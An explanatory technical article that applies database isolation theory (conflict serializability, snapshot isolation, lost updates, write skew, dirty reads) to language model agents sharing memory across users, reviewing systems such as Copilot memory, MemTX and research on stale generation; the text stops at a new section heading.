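# Isolation guarantees for language model agents that share memory across users

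## Shared agent memory and the database idea of isolation

A language model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by reading material, calling tools and acting on the results. The model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so developers give the agent an external store for notes. The store becomes a shared memory when the agent writes to it while serving one user and reads from it while serving another. A correction that one engineer makes on Monday can then change the code that the agent writes for a colleague on Tuesday. This sharing is usually intended, but it can cause problems if the correction was wrong, right only for the first engineer, or unfinished when the agent read it for the colleague.

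Database engineers have worked on one part of this problem since the 1970s. When many clients read and write the same data at once, such as bank balances or seat reservations, a database can guarantee that certain kinds of interference won't happen. These guarantees are graded into isolation levels, which are defined exactly, so an engineer can check a recorded run against them. Unlike a bank's software, an agent stores mostly sentences, and it spends seconds or minutes generating text between reading a record and writing one. How far the database guarantees apply to agents depends on what the shared memory holds and what the guarantees cover.

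### What a shared memory holds and how an agent uses it

Tencent's Team Memory, for example, is an open-source system that went into beta in August 2026. *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* (Kerner, 2026) describes its four kinds of content. Chat Memory holds preferences, facts and decisions from conversations, condensed through four layers from the raw transcript to a lasting profile of the user. A Skill is a procedure taken from completed work, and someone reviews it before the team shares it. The other two are a set of linked pages made from documents and an index of a codebase's files, symbols and calls.

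The hosted agent service that Anthropic documents in *Using agent memory* has a simpler design. Each memory store is a directory of up to 10,000 text files, which the agent opens and edits with the same tools it uses for any other file. A developer can attach one store to many sessions and up to eight stores to one session, each with either read-only or read-write access.

Agents often choose what to write to memory. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot has a tool for storing memories, which the agent calls when it finds something likely to matter for later tasks. The engineering post *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) explains the design with an example from code review. The agent finds that one change updates the same version number in three files. It stores a record with a subject, a fact (the three numbers must match), the three file locations as citations,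 and a reason for remembering. Agents also acquire memories less deliberately. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists automatic summaries of dialogue, observations of the agent's surroundings and memories passed on by other agents.

Retrieval adds stored records to the text that the model reads before it acts. Copilot's first version put the most recent memories for the code repository into the prompt at the start of each session. Anthropic's agents receive a short description of each attached store and choose which files to open. Many other systems search by embedding similarity. They convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings lie close together, and return the stored texts nearest to the current request. Keyword search and searches over a graph of linked facts are also common, alone or in combination.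 Embedding similarity identifies memories on the right topic fairly well, but it is a poor way to tell whether a memory holds for the current user.

Memory stores accumulate duplicates and contradictions, so many systems add consolidation, a step in which a model merges, rewrites or deletes stored memories. Anthropic offers this as a "dreaming" session, which writes the condensed result to a new store and leaves the old one unchanged. Consolidation can change what a memory means. Lin and colleagues describe a test called PASB, in which a user makes a claim in one session and the agent answers questions in a new one. The agent's notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had, and when the experimenters edited those notes, the agent relied on the claim less. Lin and colleagues also review an experiment called MemForm, in which changing the order of consolidation could change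 the agent's later behaviour even when each experience was valid.

GitHub considered a consolidation service but decided not to start with one because of its cost and complexity at GitHub's scale. Instead, Copilot checks each memory when it uses it. The agent opens the cited lines of code, and if they contradict the memory, it should store a corrected version. Memories expire after 28 days without use, according to GitHub's current documentation. GitHub tested the check by planting false memories with irrelevant or nonexistent citations. The agents caught the contradictions in every test case, though GitHub did not publish the number of cases. The method depends on having something outside the memory to compare it with, such as code. There is usually nothing to compare with a remark such as "we always do it this way for this client", and for personal preferences Copilot relies on the model's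 judgment about whether they still apply.

The case for one store is that people don't each have to teach the agent the same thing. In GitHub's example, a newcomer later updates the version number in only one of the three files, and the agent points out the other two because it learned the rule from an experienced colleague's work. In GitHub's randomised comparisons, real developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it had none. Positive feedback on review comments rose from 75% to 77% with memory. These figures support memory more directly than sharing, because they compare memory with no memory. A private store for each developer might have brought some of the same gain.

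GitHub has since separated personal memories from shared ones. Until May 2026, Copilot stored memories only by repository, where they could affect everyone working on it. GitHub then added personal preferences that apply to one user across repositories "without affecting other users in the same repository" (*Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users*, 2026). Later that month, GitHub (2026) changed the permission prompt to show whether all contributors will see a memory before it is stored. In Tencent's Team Memory, new items are private until someone shares them, but Kerner found nothing in Tencent's documentation on what happens when two agents' memories of the same thing conflict.

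### Transactions, histories and conflicts

Suppose two team members start the agent at the same time. Each run is an agent operation, in which the agent reads from memory, generates with the model for seconds or minutes, and then writes to memory. While the first run is generating, the second can change a note that the first has already read. Anthropic's API has a check for the simplest case. A program that updates a memory can send a hash (a short fingerprint) of the text it read earlier, and the service applies the update only if the stored text still has the same hash. Otherwise, the program has to read the memory again and retry. The check is optional and covers one memory at a time.

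A transaction is a group of reads and writes that a database treats as one unit. Either it commits, and all its writes take effect, or it aborts, and none do. A history is the recorded order of the reads, writes, commits and aborts of several transactions. The usual shorthand comes from work such as *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995). In this shorthand, `w1(x)` means that transaction 1 (T1) writes item x, `r2(x)` means that T2 reads it, `c1` means that T1 commits, and `a1` means that T1 aborts.

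Two actions conflict if they belong to different transactions, touch the same item, and at least one of them is a write. That gives three cases:

- **Write-read.** T1 writes x and T2 then reads it. T2 has seen T1's work, so T1 has to come first in any equivalent order.
- **Write-write.** T1 writes x and T2 then overwrites it. The surviving value is T2's, so T1 has to come first.
- **Read-write.** T1 reads x and T2 then overwrites it. T1 saw the old value, so T1 has to come first here too, even if it commits later than T2.

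The precedence graph, which Berenson and colleagues call the dependency graph, has a node for each committed transaction and an arrow from one transaction to another whenever an action of the first precedes a conflicting action of the second. If the graph has no cycle, one can order the transactions so that every arrow points forward, and running them one at a time in that order gives the same reads and final state as the original history. Such a history is conflict-serializable. If the graph has a cycle, no such order exists, because some transaction would have to run both before and after another.

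A history from Berenson and colleagues makes a small example. Item x starts at 100, T1 wants to add 30 and T2 wants to add 20:

`r1(x=100)  r2(x=100)  w2(x=120)  c2  w1(x=130)  c1`

T1 read x before T2 wrote it, so there is an arrow from T1 to T2. T2 read x before T1 wrote it, so there is also an arrow from T2 to T1 (T2 also wrote x before T1 did, which is a second reason for that arrow). The two arrows form a cycle, so the history is not equivalent to either serial order. Either serial order would have ended at 150, but this history ends at 130 because T2's addition is lost.

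Overlap alone does no harm. Compare this history:

`r1(x=100)  r2(y=7)  w1(x=130)  c1  r2(x=130)  w2(x=150)  c2`

T2 again starts before T1 has committed. This time x has one conflict of each kind, and all three arrows point from T1 to T2. No transaction writes y, so y adds no arrow. The graph has no cycle, so the history is equivalent to running T1 and then T2.

The test depends only on which items the transactions touched and in what order. Even if T1 and T2 in the first history had both written the same value, the cycle would remain. The size of an "item" is also a choice. Berenson and colleagues allow anything from a table row to a whole table, or a message on a queue. In a shared memory, an item could be one note or the entire store, and the larger the item, the more often two agents will conflict.

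### The levels and what they exclude

Serializability guarantees that running transactions concurrently is equivalent to running them one at a time in some order. The database can use any such order, not just the order in which the requests arrived. The classical way to provide this guarantee is two-phase locking. A transaction locks everything it reads or writes, and other transactions that need a conflicting lock wait. Once a transaction has released any lock, it cannot take another.

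Waiting slows transactions, so databases also offer weaker guarantees. Oracle, MySQL and PostgreSQL, among others, let an application choose an isolation level for each transaction, as Xiong, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *Semantic Conformance of Concurrency Control Protocols under Mixed Isolation Levels*. An isolation level is a guarantee that rules out certain anomalies, which are patterns in a history. Seven anomalies are the main ones used to define the levels. In the patterns below, P stands for a search condition, such as "all open tasks".

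| Anomaly | Pattern | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty write | `w1(x) … w2(x)` before T1 ends | T2 overwrites a value that T1 has not yet committed |
| Dirty read | `w1(x) … r2(x)` before T1 ends | T2 reads a value that T1 may still withdraw |
| Non-repeatable read | `r1(x) … w2(x)` before T1 ends | T2 changes an item that T1 has read, so T1 could get a different answer by reading again |
| Phantom | `r1(P) … w2(y in P)` before T1 ends | T2 adds, changes or deletes a record that falls under T1's search |
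| Lost update | `r1(x) … w2(x) … w1(x) … c1` | T1 wipes out T2's update with a value worked out from the older one |
| Read skew | `r1(x) … w2(x) … w2(y) … c2 … r1(y)` | T1 sees x from before T2's change and y from after it |
| Write skew | `r1(x) … r2(y) … w1(y) … w2(x)`, both commit | Each transaction writes what the other has read, and together they can break a rule that each kept alone |

Four of the levels can be ranked from weakest to strongest, but snapshot isolation doesn't fit neatly into that order. Under snapshot isolation, each transaction reads the data that was committed when it started, so it never waits to read. When it tries to commit, the database checks whether another transaction has since committed a write to any item it also wrote. If so, the later transaction aborts, a rule called first-committer-wins. The comparison below comes from Berenson and colleagues.

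| Level | Dirty write | Dirty read | Non-repeatable read | Phantom | Lost update | Read skew | Write skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read uncommitted | excluded | possible | possible | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| Read committed | excluded | excluded | possible | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| Repeatable read | excluded | excluded | excluded | possible | excluded | excluded | excluded |
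| Snapshot isolation | excluded | excluded | excluded | sometimes | excluded | excluded | possible |
| Serializable | excluded | excluded | excluded | excluded | excluded | excluded | excluded |

The row for snapshot isolation needs some explaining. Suppose two accounts x and y hold 50 each, and the bank's rule is that their sum must stay positive. In the example from Berenson and colleagues, two transactions each read both balances and each take 90 from one account:

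`r1(x=50)  r1(y=50)  r2(x=50)  r2(y=50)  w1(y=-40)  w2(x=-40)  c1  c2`

Either withdrawal alone would leave a total of 10, but together they leave minus 80. The precedence graph has a cycle of two read-write arrows, but first-committer-wins allows both transactions to commit because they wrote different items. Anthropic's fingerprint check would also pass this pair if x and y were two notes and each program checked only the note it was about to change.

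The "sometimes" under phantoms comes from a similar case. A rule limits a set of tasks to eight hours in total. Two transactions each search the set, find seven hours and add a one-hour task, which brings the total to nine. Neither transaction's search results change while it runs, so snapshot isolation excludes phantoms in the narrow sense. The limit is still broken because each transaction's snapshot lacks the task the other one added.

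Berenson and colleagues also doubted that snapshot isolation suits long transactions that compete with short ones for the same items. A long transaction will probably abort because another transaction is likely to write at least one of those items first. They had ordinary database programs in mind, but an agent operation that pauses for minutes to generate text is also a long transaction by database standards.

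### Repairing the definitions

The 1992 standard for SQL, the main language for querying databases, named four levels (the ones above except snapshot isolation) and described them through three phenomena: dirty read, non-repeatable read and phantom. The descriptions were in English, and Berenson and colleagues showed that they were flawed in several ways.

The standard's wording allowed a strict reading and a broad one. On the strict reading, a dirty read occurs only if T1 later aborts and T2 commits, so that T2 has used a value that was never committed. Suppose T1 is moving 40 from account x to account y, both of which start at 50. T2 adds up the accounts in the middle of the transfer and finds 10 plus 50, for a total of 60 instead of 100. Both transactions then commit. Neither transaction aborted or read the same record twice, and no search results changed, so on the strict reading none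 of the three phenomena occurred. Berenson and colleagues concluded that the standard had to mean the broad reading, which forbids the risky sequence whatever happens afterwards. They also widened the definition of a phantom, which in the standard covered only new records, to include updates and deletions.

The ANSI SQL-92 definitions of isolation levels omitted dirty writes, in which one transaction overwrites another's uncommitted change. If T1 sets x and y to 1 while T2 sets both to 2, and their writes interleave, the database can end up with x at 2 and y at 1, even though either transaction alone would leave them equal. Dirty writes also make it impossible to undo an aborted transaction safely, because restoring the old value may erase another transaction's newer one. Berenson and colleagues argued that every isolation level should exclude dirty writes.

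The most important correction, which concerned the highest isolation level, was that forbidding a list of anomalies guarantees serializability only if the list is complete. The standard did require "fully serializable execution" in a separate clause, but readers tended to look at its table of three phenomena and conclude that excluding those was enough. Snapshot isolation excludes all three on the strict reading and still allows the two withdrawals.

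The broad patterns have their own problem, which Berenson and colleagues acknowledged: they are really locking rules stated in another form. In the history `w1(x) r2(x) c1 c2`, T2 reads T1's value before T1 commits, T1 commits that value unchanged, and T2 commits afterwards. The result is equivalent to running T1 and then T2, so nothing has gone wrong, yet the history contains the broad dirty-read pattern. A locking database would never produce this history. An optimistic database, which runs transactions without locks and checks them at the end, might produce it, and there would be no good reason to prevent that.

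Adya (1999), in *Weak Consistency*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, objected that the existing definitions were either imprecise or ruled out efficient techniques of this optimistic kind. Adya instead defined the levels on the graph, where each arrow is labelled with a type of conflict and each level forbids certain cycles. The lowest level forbids cycles made only of write-write arrows. The counterpart of read committed forbids cycles of write-write and write-read arrows, and also forbids reading a value that its writer withdrew or later changed. Serializability forbids every cycle, including those with read-write arrows, which Adya calls anti-dependencies. *A New Basis for an SQL Isolation Level Standard*, by Adya, Liskov and O'Neil, proposes replacing the standard's text with this approach because it applies equally to locking, optimistic and multi-version databases. The approach also suits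 agents better, because a designer who does not want to hold locks while a model generates text can still check whether the resulting history meets a given level. Lost update and write skew both depend on read-write arrows, and a long pause between reading and writing gives other transactions more time to create those arrows by overwriting what was read.

Newer definitions are more compact. Xiong and colleagues put all committed transactions in one commit order and specify which earlier transactions each one sees. Some rules apply at every isolation level. For example, a transaction reads its own writes, and otherwise the latest value it can see. Serializability adds one condition, that each transaction sees every transaction before it in the commit order. Snapshot isolation is weaker. A transaction must see everything in the commit order up to some point and nothing after it, and what it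 sees must include every earlier transaction that wrote an item it also writes. In the example of the two withdrawals, T2 does not see T1, which snapshot isolation allows because they wrote different items.

Isolation levels are still hard to compare by hand, even with precise definitions. Barros, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Transactional Isolation Levels with ISOLDE*, built a program that searches for a history that one definition allows and another forbids. They used it to find a mistake in another group's published definition of a standard level. A database testing tool was already using that definition.

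### Two meanings of isolation

In databases, isolation concerns the effects of concurrency. Suppose an agent stores a note about an employee's salary while helping a manager, then retrieves the note an hour later and repeats it to someone who shouldn't know the salary. The first transaction committed before the second began, so the history is already serial, and its precedence graph has one arrow and no cycle. Even a database running at its strictest isolation level would therefore allow this disclosure.

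Security engineers also use "isolation" to mean limits on who may learn from whom and who may influence whom. Lin and colleagues treat these as two objectives. Confidentiality concerns what passes improperly from one user to another, and integrity concerns whether the information and authority behind a memory survive as agents write and rewrite it. The strictest version of isolation, noninterference, requires that removing one user's actions would not change what another user sees. Shared memory violates this requirement by design, at least between users who are meant to learn from one another.

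Security isolation usually relies on permissions. Tencent Cloud documents a shared agent memory in a PostgreSQL database where each record is visible only to its creator, to the agents of one project or to the whole team, and the database applies that rule to every row it returns. Microsoft, in *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, warns users to keep credentials and sensitive personal information out of Copilot's memory because repository facts are "shared, not private notes".

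Permissions don't prevent conflicts between agents that are allowed to edit the same note. Two agents on the same project can still read the note at the same moment and overwrite each other's changes. Anthropic's service has separate controls for access and for conflicting edits, and a developer who wants both kinds of isolation has to set up both. Read-only access stops a session from changing a store, while the fingerprint check stops one permitted update from erasing another.

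## Which database anomalies have counterparts in agents

Suppose the agent is working at the same time for Ana and Ben, who are on the same team. Ana's run is transaction T1, Ben's is T2, and both use the team's shared memory. All seven classical anomalies can then occur in the team's notes. Most studies of these anomalies ran several agents on one task, or several database writers on one table, so applying their results to separate users is an inference. This is fairly safe for the patterns, because a history looks the same regardless of who requested each transaction. It is weaker for the rates, which depend on how often two people's requests touch the same note at the same time.

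### Lost updates and dirty writes

The team keeps a note on how to release its software. Ana tells the agent that the server has a new name, and Ben tells it to add a backup step. Each run reads the same old version and writes back the whole note with one change:

`r1(note=old)  r2(note=old)  w2(note=old+backup)  c2  w1(note=old+server)  c1`

Ben's backup step is gone, and neither run reported an error. The two edits were to different sentences, but one overwrote the other because each run rewrote the whole note.

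Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, produced lost updates of this kind on Letta, a platform where several agents can share one block of memory. Khan asked four agents at the same moment to read the plan in the block and append a next step. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared, as would happen if only the last write in each round survived. Letta's documentation warns about such losses and advises having each agent write in its own section.

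ByteDance's agent application deer-flow had a lost update in ordinary use. A bug report from May 2026 describes a to-do list that is visible while the agent works but vanishes when the run ends. According to the project's regression test, the list is lost when a later step sends an update with an empty to-do field. By default, LangGraph, the underlying framework, keeps the last value written, so the empty field replaces the list. Khan reproduced the loss of two to-do items under this default and found that both survived once a merge rule combined old and new values. The merge rule then clashed with another component that declared the same field with a different type, and removing the rule brings the bug back. The bug shows that a widely used framework can silently drop a write by default, although the conflict here was between steps of a single run rather than between two users.

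A dirty write needs two notes that should agree. Suppose each run sets a release date and then adjusts a checklist to match:

`w1(date=Mon)  w2(date=Tue)  w2(checklist=Tue)  w1(checklist=Mon)  c1  c2`

The team ends up with a Tuesday release and a Monday checklist, a combination neither run would have produced alone. A memory store allows this if it applies each edit immediately instead of grouping a run's edits into a transaction.

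### Reads from different moments

Ana asks for a quote for a client. Her run reads the client's budget, drafts the quote, and reads the budget again to check the total. Ben's run changes the figure in between:

`r1(budget=10000)  w2(budget=8000)  c2  r1(budget=8000)`

A non-repeatable read occurs when a transaction reads the same item twice and gets different values because another transaction changed it in between. An ordinary program can replace the first value with the second. When an agent is writing a price quote, however, the first value usually stays in the prompt, so the model generates the rest of the quote with both figures in its context.

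In read skew, the two readings concern different notes. Ana's run reads a summary, Ben's run updates both the summary and the document behind it, and Ana's run then opens the document:

`r1(summary=v1)  w2(summary=v2)  w2(source=v2)  c2  r1(source=v2)`

Ana's agent may now cite a source that no longer supports its statement. Qiu and Chen (2026), in *Read Boundaries in Agent Memory*, measured this problem in Cognee, a memory service for agents. A recall in Cognee takes several reads, and an update can arrive between them. At about 20 recalls a second, 199 of 12,010 recalls (1.7%) returned conflicting material when updates were spaced out, and 284 of 12,010 (2.4%) did when updates came in bursts. Locking out updates for the whole recall or checking at the end whether one had arrived removed every conflict. In a second service, Hindsight, taking all the reads from one PostgreSQL snapshot removed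 the mismatch in ten controlled pairs of runs, and the 95th-percentile recall time rose from 19 to 29 milliseconds. Snapshots, the usual database remedy, work well here because a recall is short and the snapshot doesn't have to be held while a model generates text.

For a phantom, suppose a client complains by email to both Ana and Ben. Each run searches for an open task about the complaint (P), finds none and creates one:

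`r1(P: none)  r2(P: none)  w1(task A in P)  w2(task B in P)  c1  c2`

The client gets two calls. Here P is at least a definite condition, whereas in a similarity search it is harder to say which new notes would have matched.

### Write skew

The team's rule is that someone must cover Friday. Ana and Ben are both down to work, and each tells the agent that they would like the day off. Each run reads that two people are covering and records its own user as absent:

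`r1(Ana=in)  r1(Ben=in)  r2(Ana=in)  r2(Ben=in)  w1(Ana=out)  w2(Ben=out)  c1  c2`

Write skew can occur when two agent runs each record a different person's absence on Friday, leaving nobody to cover that day. Snapshot isolation lets both runs commit because they wrote different records. Some systems avoid conflicts by giving each agent its own copy of the shared state and merging the copies at the end. The two absences would merge cleanly, since they are in different places, and Friday would still be uncovered. *CoAgent* (2026) compares the protection from this approach to that of read committed, an isolation level that allows write skew.

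In a serial order, the second run would find only one person left. That protects the team only if the agent then applies the rule, and a database can check this only if the rule is written in a form that a program can test. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) uses such rules for agents that each see only their own part of the data. It defines write skew as reaching a state that breaks a rule spanning several parts, and rules it out by proving that every reachable state passes all the declared rules. Such a proof cannot cover the Friday rule if that rule exists only as a remark in somebody's chat.

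### Dirty reads and how MemTX prevents them

Ana's run looks up order 841 and notes that the customer can have a refund. Before it finishes, Ben's run reads the note and pays the customer. Ana's run then discovers that the lookup was wrong and abandons its work:

`w1(841=refundable)  r2(841=refundable)  T2 pays the refund  c2  a1`

Removing Ana's note from the database would not recover the money. The read committed isolation level would have hidden the note from Ben's run. Many agent memories have no equivalent level, because they treat each write as final as soon as they accept it.

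Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, built a layer between agents and their memory that separates recording something from letting others rely on it. A new record starts as tentative, and at committed read and above, other agents cannot see it. When the run asks to commit, MemTX makes four checks:

1. The writer's stated confidence must be at least 0.6, unless the source has very high authority.
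2. The record's period of validity must include the present.
3. The record must not conflict with another value for the same attribute. If another run committed a rival value after this run took its snapshot, the new record fails as late. Otherwise the source with more authority wins, and a tie between different sources goes to the user.
4. Nothing that the record derives from may be awaiting withdrawal.

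Records that pass become committed. MemTX also has a gate in front of tools whose effects cannot be undone, such as refunds and outgoing email. The gate blocks calls to these tools while any tentative record outside the run's snapshot is pending, so Ben's agent could not have paid while Ana's draft was open. Even drafts unrelated to the action block it, so in a memory with many users, a stream of them could hold up everyone's refunds.

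If a committed record later proves wrong, MemTX follows the recorded links to everything that agents derived from it. It revokes dependent beliefs, sets summaries aside for rebuilding, and logs a compensating step for each reversible tool action. It can only record the damage from irreversible actions, such as a refund that has already gone out.

Li and colleagues compared MemTX with eight other ways of managing memory on 90 cases. Sixty were traps, and 30 were controls in which the agent should go ahead, so a system could not do well by blocking everything. With five language models, MemTX succeeded in 76% to 96% of cases. It came first with four models and statistically tied with the best alternative on the fifth, GPT-5.5. On 56 harder cases that combined several faults, it scored 88% to 93% with four models and 52% with the weakest. In a further 24 refund episodes, agents using MemTX never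 took an irreversible action based on a wrong value, while agents using the alternatives did so in 12.5% to 50% of episodes, depending on the method and model.

Li and colleagues wrote these cases around the failures that MemTX targets, so the results show that its mechanisms work but don't measure how often users need them. MemTX has five isolation levels, which differ in how far a record must have progressed before a run may read it. In a scripted version of the 90 cases with no model involved, the weakest level allowed about one dirty read for every nine cases, and 69% of cases succeeded. Committed read removed the dirty reads and raised success to 80%, and the three stricter levels brought no further improvement. In separate tests with two language models, removing either the handling of contradictions, the inheritance of privacy limits, or the repair of derived records lowered scores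 by about eleven points. So ordinary read committed dealt with the dirty reads, and much of MemTX's remaining advantage came from rules about what records mean and where they came from.

Two families of hard cases exposed gaps. In one, an agent copied private content into a shared summary and then acted on it. Every method failed all of these cases with every model, because the agent could copy the text without declaring where it came from. In the other, MemTX correctly rejected a late write, but the agent tried again in a new transaction. The new snapshot already contained the rival value, so the write no longer counted as late. Database rules treat the second attempt as valid because the agent could take the rival value into account, but whether it did depends on its reasoning.

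### What PostgreSQL allows on memory rows

In *TOKI*, Wang (2026) tested four of the anomalies on agent memories stored as rows in PostgreSQL. Each row holds a fact about a subject, such as which medicine a patient takes. The table gives the share of runs, out of 30 per setting, in which each anomaly occurred with two writers (or one reader and one writer for read skew).

| Anomaly | Read committed | Repeatable read | Serializable |
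|---|---|---|---|
| Lost update | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Read skew | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Write skew | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Phantom | 100% | 100% | 0% |

PostgreSQL's "repeatable read" is snapshot isolation, so it allows write skew, unlike the locking version that Berenson and colleagues defined. The rates are either 0% or 100% because Wang forced the transactions to overlap in a way that would cause the anomaly. In the write-skew test, two competing memories had equal weight, and each writer read both and promoted a different one, so both ended up promoted. The phantom test resembled the Friday problem, with each writer counting the matching entries and then adding another. The results show which anomalies each level permits, and they match the theory exactly.

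Wang repeated the lost-update test with up to 16 writers on one row. Under the two stricter isolation levels, one writer committed and the rest aborted, so 15 of 16 aborted in the largest runs. Under read committed, no writer aborted, and every run with more than one writer lost updates.

Agent memories stored in rows get the usual database protection if the read and the write belong to the same transaction. An agent framework may instead read in one transaction, let the model generate, and write in another. The database then has no record that the write depended on the earlier read, so even serializable isolation would not catch a lost update.

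Wang also describes three problems in stores where a language model decides which of two contradictory memories to keep. The first is that the model may choose differently each time it is asked. Suppose one memory has Alice on penicillin and a later one has her on amoxicillin. If the model picks penicillin with probability *p* each time, two independent calls disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which reaches one half when *p* is one half. In Wang's test, five designs that asked the model again each time gave different answers in 17% to 20% of consecutive pairs on average. A design that saved the first verdict and reused it had no disagreements in 245 pairs. The second problem is a write skew in which one run stores a conclusion while another revises the confidence scores the conclusion was based on. The third is that the losing memory disappears without a recoverable record. All six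 agent-memory systems that Wang assessed allowed at least one of these problems. Only the second is a classical anomaly as it stands. The first becomes one if the store treats the model's verdict as a record that later runs read.

### Memories that change while the model generates

Khan formalizes the agent operation, with its read, generate and write phases. The read phase covers both memory items and the list of available tools, and the log records when it occurs. All the writes take effect together at a later time. Other operations can commit during the generate phase, and nothing locks what the first operation read.

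The central anomaly in this model is stale generation. Suppose Ana asks the agent to book a hotel for a team trip. Her run reads the date and starts to draft the booking, and meanwhile Ben moves the trip by a week:

`r1(date=14 June)  w2(date=21 June)  c2  w1(booking=14 June)  c1`

Khan defines operation *i* as stale if, after *i* reads an item and before *i* writes, a different agent's operation *j* writes a value to that item that differs from the one *i* read (`read(i) < write(j) < write(i)`). Because the definition requires different agents, a service where one agent works for all users would have to count each user's run as a separate agent.

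A snapshot alone does not prevent this. It guarantees that what a run reads was correct at one moment, and 14 June was correct when Ana's run read it. Ben's run changed the date later, between the snapshot and the commit. First-committer-wins doesn't help either, because Ana's run wrote the booking, not the date. Khan confirmed this with a model checker, a program that searches the possible histories of a small system. It found a history in which every read matches the snapshot and stale generation still occurs.

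Serializability does not always prevent it either. The history has a single conflict, from Ana's read of the date to Ben's write, so its precedence graph has one arrow and no cycle. It is equivalent to a serial order in which Ana books first and Ben then changes the date. This equivalence does not help Ana, because her agent actually made the booking after the date had changed. If Ben's run had also looked for existing bookings and found none, a second arrow pointing back to Ana's run would complete a cycle, and a serializable database would abort one of the two runs. Khan's condition is stricter because it requires whatever an operation read to still be current when the operation commits.

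Khan tested a runtime that makes this check only for operations that write to memory. In a support workflow, stale generation fell from 33% of sessions to 3%. In the three remaining sessions, one agent wrote a ticket twice, and a second agent read the first version and passed on its decision without writing anything to memory, so the runtime had no write to check. The same could happen between users whenever an agent answers from memory without saving anything, since a person can act on the answer.

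### Tools that change and effects that cannot be undone

The other four anomalies in Khan's catalogue concern tools, withdrawn work and separate copies of memory.

**Phantom tool.** Ana's run plans to use a calendar tool. An administrator's run removes the tool while the model is generating, and Ana's run then tries to call it:

`r1(tools={calendar, email})  w2(tools={email})  c2  T1 calls calendar`

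One could store the list of tools as another item in memory and treat an agent's use of an outdated list as a kind of stale read. Classical isolation does not model this case, because a database transaction does not normally choose its operations from a list that other users can edit.

**Causal cascade.** Ana's run commits a plan, Ben's run reads it and commits a result, and Ana's side then withdraws the plan:

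`w1(plan)  c1  r2(plan)  w2(result)  c2  T1 withdraws the plan`

Ben's run read committed data, whereas a dirty read returns uncommitted data. The problem arises because agent systems sometimes cancel finished work, which a database does not do to a committed transaction. Khan tested this with three language models, using one agent to plan, another to carry out the plan and a third to decide whether to withdraw it. The withdrawal rate was zero with Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.5% with GPT-4o mini and 44.5% with Llama 3.2. In all 120 sessions with a withdrawal, an unprotected system left the dependent result in place. A system that tracked who had read what and also cancelled dependent work left no such results in place.

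**Tool-effect reordering** occurs when one operation issues several tool calls in one order and their effects arrive in another. Khan reproduced this in LangGraph, which runs the tool calls from one model response at the same time. The task was to create a database, update its structure, load data, build a search index and open the service to live traffic. GPT-4o mini issued several calls at once in all 30 trials, and the effects arrived out of order in 22 of them. In some, live traffic went to a database that did not exist yet. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued one call at a time and avoided the problem. LangGraph still returned the results in the intended order, so a developer reading the transcript would have seen nothing wrong. Khan simulated the tools and their delays, so the result is little evidence of how often reordering happens in real services. The anomaly can occur with only one user, although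 it may affect others.

In a **split view**, two runs read the same note from different copies of the memory, one of which is out of date. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives the example of one agent updating a customer's shipping address while another keeps retrieving the old one. Distributed databases have the same problem, so little about it is specific to agents.

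Khan arranges four of these anomalies into levels. L0 excludes none of them, and each later level excludes one more: L1 stale generation, L2 causal cascades, L3 tool-effect reordering and L4 phantom tools. Split view is outside the scheme because the basic model has only one copy of the memory. The order of the levels is a practical choice, and Khan notes that 23 other orders would be equally valid. L1 concerns the timing of reads and writes, as database levels do, but the higher levels also cover withdrawn work, outside effects and the tool list, so the levels don't correspond one to one with those of a database.

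Several of these anomalies are more serious when an agent acts outside the database. A database can abort a transaction by discarding its writes, but aborting an agent's memory update does not undo an email or payment the agent has already sent. Any check that the agent's information is still current therefore has to happen before the tool call, because a check when the agent saves its notes may come too late.

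### How often stale generation occurs, and when it matters

Khan ran three workloads 100 times each with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Stale generation occurred in 1% of sessions when one agent planned and another carried out the plan strictly afterwards. It occurred in 100% when an editor and a reviewer both had to read the same document before either could write. Khan engineered these two extremes to check that the detector could tell different workloads apart. In the support workflow, where the result depended on the order in which three agents happened to call their tools, the rate was 35%. None of these figures estimates how common the problem is in deployed systems.

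Khan then tried six scenarios modelled on published example code. In the five where agents shared no changeable data, stale generation never occurred in 500 sessions. In the sixth, where three agents used a common workspace, it occurred in 90 of 100 sessions. Khan also applied the detector to a public collection of 1,242 records from existing multi-agent systems. It found no cases in the 600 records it could interpret, mostly because few of those systems had agents reading and then overwriting the same data. Agents do this in a memory shared across users, so the workspace result is the closer comparison. However, three agents taking turns on one task will overlap far more than colleagues who use the agent a few times a day.

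Khan found no deployed framework that keeps using an old read throughout a long generation. LangGraph and Letta, the two Khan examined most closely, refresh the shared data at each generation step. Loading memories only once, at the start of a session, as GitHub's first version of Copilot memory did, would seem to give them more time to go stale, but Khan did not test a design that does this.

Stale generation may not affect an agent's decisions. The detector compares text, so it also flags rewording. In one session it flagged a task description that had changed from planning and organising a file system to continuing to organise it. Khan gave agents the newer text and checked whether their decisions changed. The reviewer's decision changed in all 43 flagged cases, because it had been reviewing a document that was not there yet. An engineer's decision changed in 18 of 33 cases, and an editor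 writing independently of the shared text changed its decision in none of 100. The harm therefore depends on what the agent uses the memory for, which the history does not record.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured the effect of blocking every action whose data has changed. They used 16 infrastructure operations, such as approving a set of data for release, and paired harmful changes with harmless ones. For example, a failed validation and a routine audit entry both give the record a new version number, but only the failed validation makes the release unsafe. In 1,600 harmless races on PostgreSQL, checking the version number blocked 80% of the actions, while checking the stated safety conditions blocked none. Neither check let through an unsafe action that those conditions covered, but the safety-condition check missed all five extra hazards that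 the conditions left out. A shared memory made of sentences would often have no such conditions to check, because nobody has listed what must stay true for a note to remain safe to use.

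## Contamination between users that a serial order does not prevent

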